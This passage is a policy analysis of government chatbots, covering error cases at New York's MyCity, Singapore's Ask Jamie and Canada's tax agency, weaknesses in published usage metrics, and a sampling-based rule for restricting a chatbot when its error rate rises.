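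During the 2026 tax season, the new chatbot held over 445,000 sessions that allowed users to find answers to more than 657,000 questions, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026). This wording implies that every question was answered. If the chatbot's 90 per cent accuracy held up in real use, about 66,000 of the answers were wrong. The agency regularly updates its staff's accuracy, most recently 92 per cent, on its public page *Continuous service improvement at the CRA*, but the page gives no accuracy figure for the chatbot.

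The experts quoted by CFJC Today thought it was risky to turn to AI while human staff were struggling to give accurate answers. If the staff's errors come from unclear guidance, a chatbot that reads the same guidance will probably repeat them. The AI Answers trials support this, since departments that scored the tool's answers found outdated instructions and gaps on their own web pages. Several departments began to rewrite those pages.

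### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City released its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners check local rules. In 2024, journalists at The Markup and THE CITY tested it and found that it gave advice that would have led businesses to break the law. According to its answers, employers could take a share of their workers' tips, landlords could refuse tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. It also did not give the correct minimum wage, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

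New York City kept the chatbot running. Mayor Eric Adams said that his staff were identifying the problems and would end up with the best chatbot system in the world. Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called the decision "reckless and irresponsible" (NYU Tandon, *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*). The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) reported that Kevin Kim, whose department had helped create the tool, had told a panel that a government could not afford to lose people's trust even once.

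Adams had a reasonable argument, since software does improve with use and the city did correct some answers. The city also appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would accept, which was sensible. But it kept the service open while fixing it, and told users not to treat the answers as legal advice. That warning defeated the purpose of the chatbot, because a shop owner who asks whether she may refuse cash is asking about the law.

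In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, was looking for savings to help close a $12 billion budget gap. He called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible cut, putting its cost at about half a million dollars. By 4 February, about 22 months after the first reports of its errors, the city had taken the chatbot down, and its page said that the beta test had ended. Neither of The Markup's articles mentions an error rate at which the city would have closed it earlier.

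The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that the city had managed the wider MyCity programme poorly and had spent $100 million on it. Mamdani now faces calls both to expand the city's use of AI and to restrict it, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

### Singapore's Ask Jamie

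Singapore's health ministry acted much faster in October 2021. Ask Jamie, a virtual assistant used on many government websites, looked for keywords in a question and gave a stored reply, according to the government's technology agency, GovTech. When someone on the ministry's site wrote that their daughter had tested positive for Covid-19 and asked what to do, Ask Jamie recommended condoms or abstinence. Another person asked where to get a Covid test, and it explained where to get a polio vaccine, Malay Mail (2021) reported.

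One such exchange gathered about 3,200 upvotes on Reddit and others spread on WhatsApp, according to *MOH chatbot Jamie dispenses safe sex advice when asked Covid-19 questions* (How, 2021). The ministry disabled the chatbot on its site on 4 October, said it would check the system thoroughly, and directed people to the official Covid-19 website. This was a good response because it removed the faulty service quickly and left people with another source of information.

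GovTech later moved government chatbots to a new platform called VICA, which can work with different language engines. Tech Wire Asia's *Is it time to say goodbye to Singapore’s “Ask Jamie” AI chatbots?* described it as the planned successor to Ask Jamie. GovInsider's *Is it time to say goodbye to ‘Ask Jamie’?* reported that the chatbots on VICA were then due to switch from fixed rules to large language models, and that agencies could keep the name Jamie.

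Modern models make fewer errors than older chatbots, but their errors are harder to notice. When Ask Jamie answered a question about Covid with advice on condoms, users could see at once that the answer was absurd, and they shared it widely. MyCity's advice about tips sounded plausible, and journalists had to check the law to expose it. A government that waits for complaints will therefore hear mostly about obvious errors and may miss the plausible ones that mislead people.

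### What governments publish and what would show a benefit

Governments mostly publish figures that are easy to collect. Juno News' *CRA billed taxpayers over $18 million for AI chatbot* (2025) cites an official report that 70 per cent of users of the old tax chatbot's replacement reached their "goal" in November 2025, but doesn't explain how the agency knew what those goals were.

Such figures can be unreliable, as they were at the IRS, the American tax authority. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), by the watchdog TIGTA, found that the IRS made its live chat with staff permanent in June 2025 without assessing whether it or the accompanying chatbot worked. Officials had linked a fall in phone calls to the chatbots but had done no analysis to support this. One report showed an employee handling 603 chats at once, although the system allows only three.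 By TIGTA's count, 54 per cent of live chats in 2023 and 2024 ended unresolved, even though the IRS counted a chat as resolved if the employee sent the taxpayer to another department. The IRS agreed with all nine of TIGTA's recommendations.

Satisfaction is no better as a guide. Over the three trials of AI Answers, accuracy rose from 94 to 96.7 per cent while positive feedback fell from 88 to 65 per cent. The team nevertheless reported that satisfaction remained strong in the third trial, despite more complex topics. In the second trial, 21 per cent of those who found an answer helpful said it had saved them a call or a visit, but someone given a wrong answer may also believe they no longer need to call.

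| What governments publish | Its weakness | What would show a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions and questions | Wrong answers count as much as right ones | Correct claims filed after using the service |
| Satisfaction | It can fall while accuracy rises | Errors found, and the time taken to correct them |
| Calls avoided, as users report them | Misled people also think they needn't call | Actual calls, visits and hours spent, compared with a similar group |
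| Number of users | Most may have managed without it | People who claim a benefit they had previously missed |

South Korea's plan to judge AI for All largely by its number of users has the weakness described in the last row of the table. Measuring the better outcomes requires linking the assistant's records to the agency's, which raises privacy questions. Instead of tracking everyone, a government could ask a few thousand volunteers for permission to link their records.

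None of these Canadian and American results compares people who were offered a chatbot with similar people who weren't, so nobody can tell whether the chatbot or a simpler form reduced the phone calls. The second trial of AI Answers showed the invitation to randomly selected visitors, so the team could have compared them with the visitors who didn't see it.

This comparison would have needed a very large number of people, however, because few accept such invitations. Suppose 20 per cent of visitors normally phone the government within a month, 2 per cent of those invited try the assistant, and using it halves their likelihood of calling. The share of invited people who call would then fall only from 20 to 19.8 per cent, and detecting that reliably would take about 625,000 people in each group. It is much easier to ask for volunteers and give a random half of them access a month before the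 others. On the same assumptions, 10 per cent of those with access would call, compared with 20 per cent of those still waiting, and about 200 people in each group would be enough.

### A shutdown rule

Suppose an assistant normally gets 5 per cent of its answers wrong, and its operator wants to restrict it if the rate doubles to 10 per cent. Officials score 200 random answers a week, which takes about 17 hours. They can expect 10 errors in a normal week and 20 after the decline, but chance will move both numbers up and down. The threshold therefore has to balance false alarms against missed declines:

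| Restrict the service at | False alarms in a normal year | Chance of missing the decline in its first week | Average time to notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 errors | 4 | 9% | 1.1 weeks |
| 18 errors | 0.6 | 28% | 1.4 weeks |
| 21 errors | 0.06 | 56% | 2.3 weeks |

If the assistant gives 100,000 answers a week, the decline adds 5,000 wrong ones every week. Raising the threshold from 15 to 21 errors would therefore allow about 6,000 more wrong answers, on average, before anyone acted. But a team that restricts its service four times a year because of false alarms will soon ignore its own rule.

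A second sample solves much of this problem. If officials find 15 or more errors, they immediately score another 200 answers from the same week and restrict the service only if they again find 15 or more. They then have an 18 per cent chance of missing the decline in its first week and raise a false alarm about once in three years. Both risks are lower than with a single threshold of 18, and in normal times officials need the second sample only about four times a year.

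The rule is much slower to detect a small decline. If the error rate rises from 5 to 7 per cent, the two samples will take five or six weeks on average to show it, so the team should also look at each month's total. Rare but serious errors need the separate trigger in the table of responses, because a service could make dozens of them a week without one appearing among the 200 answers sampled.

Before closing a service, the operator should consider what people will use instead. If the Canadian agency had shut Charlie down in spring 2025, some of its users would have phoned. In the 2024–25 financial year, callers who chose to speak to staff waited 31 minutes on average, and in the auditors' test staff got most general questions about individual taxes wrong. Other users would have asked a commercial chatbot, which might have served them better. Closing one topic is therefore often better than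 closing the whole service, provided officials have the time and knowledge to answer the questions on it.

The rule should also set out when the service may reopen. A reasonable condition would be that the repaired version passes the fixed questions and officials then find fewer than 15 errors in 200 answers to recent real questions. They can run these questions through the closed service without showing the answers to the public.
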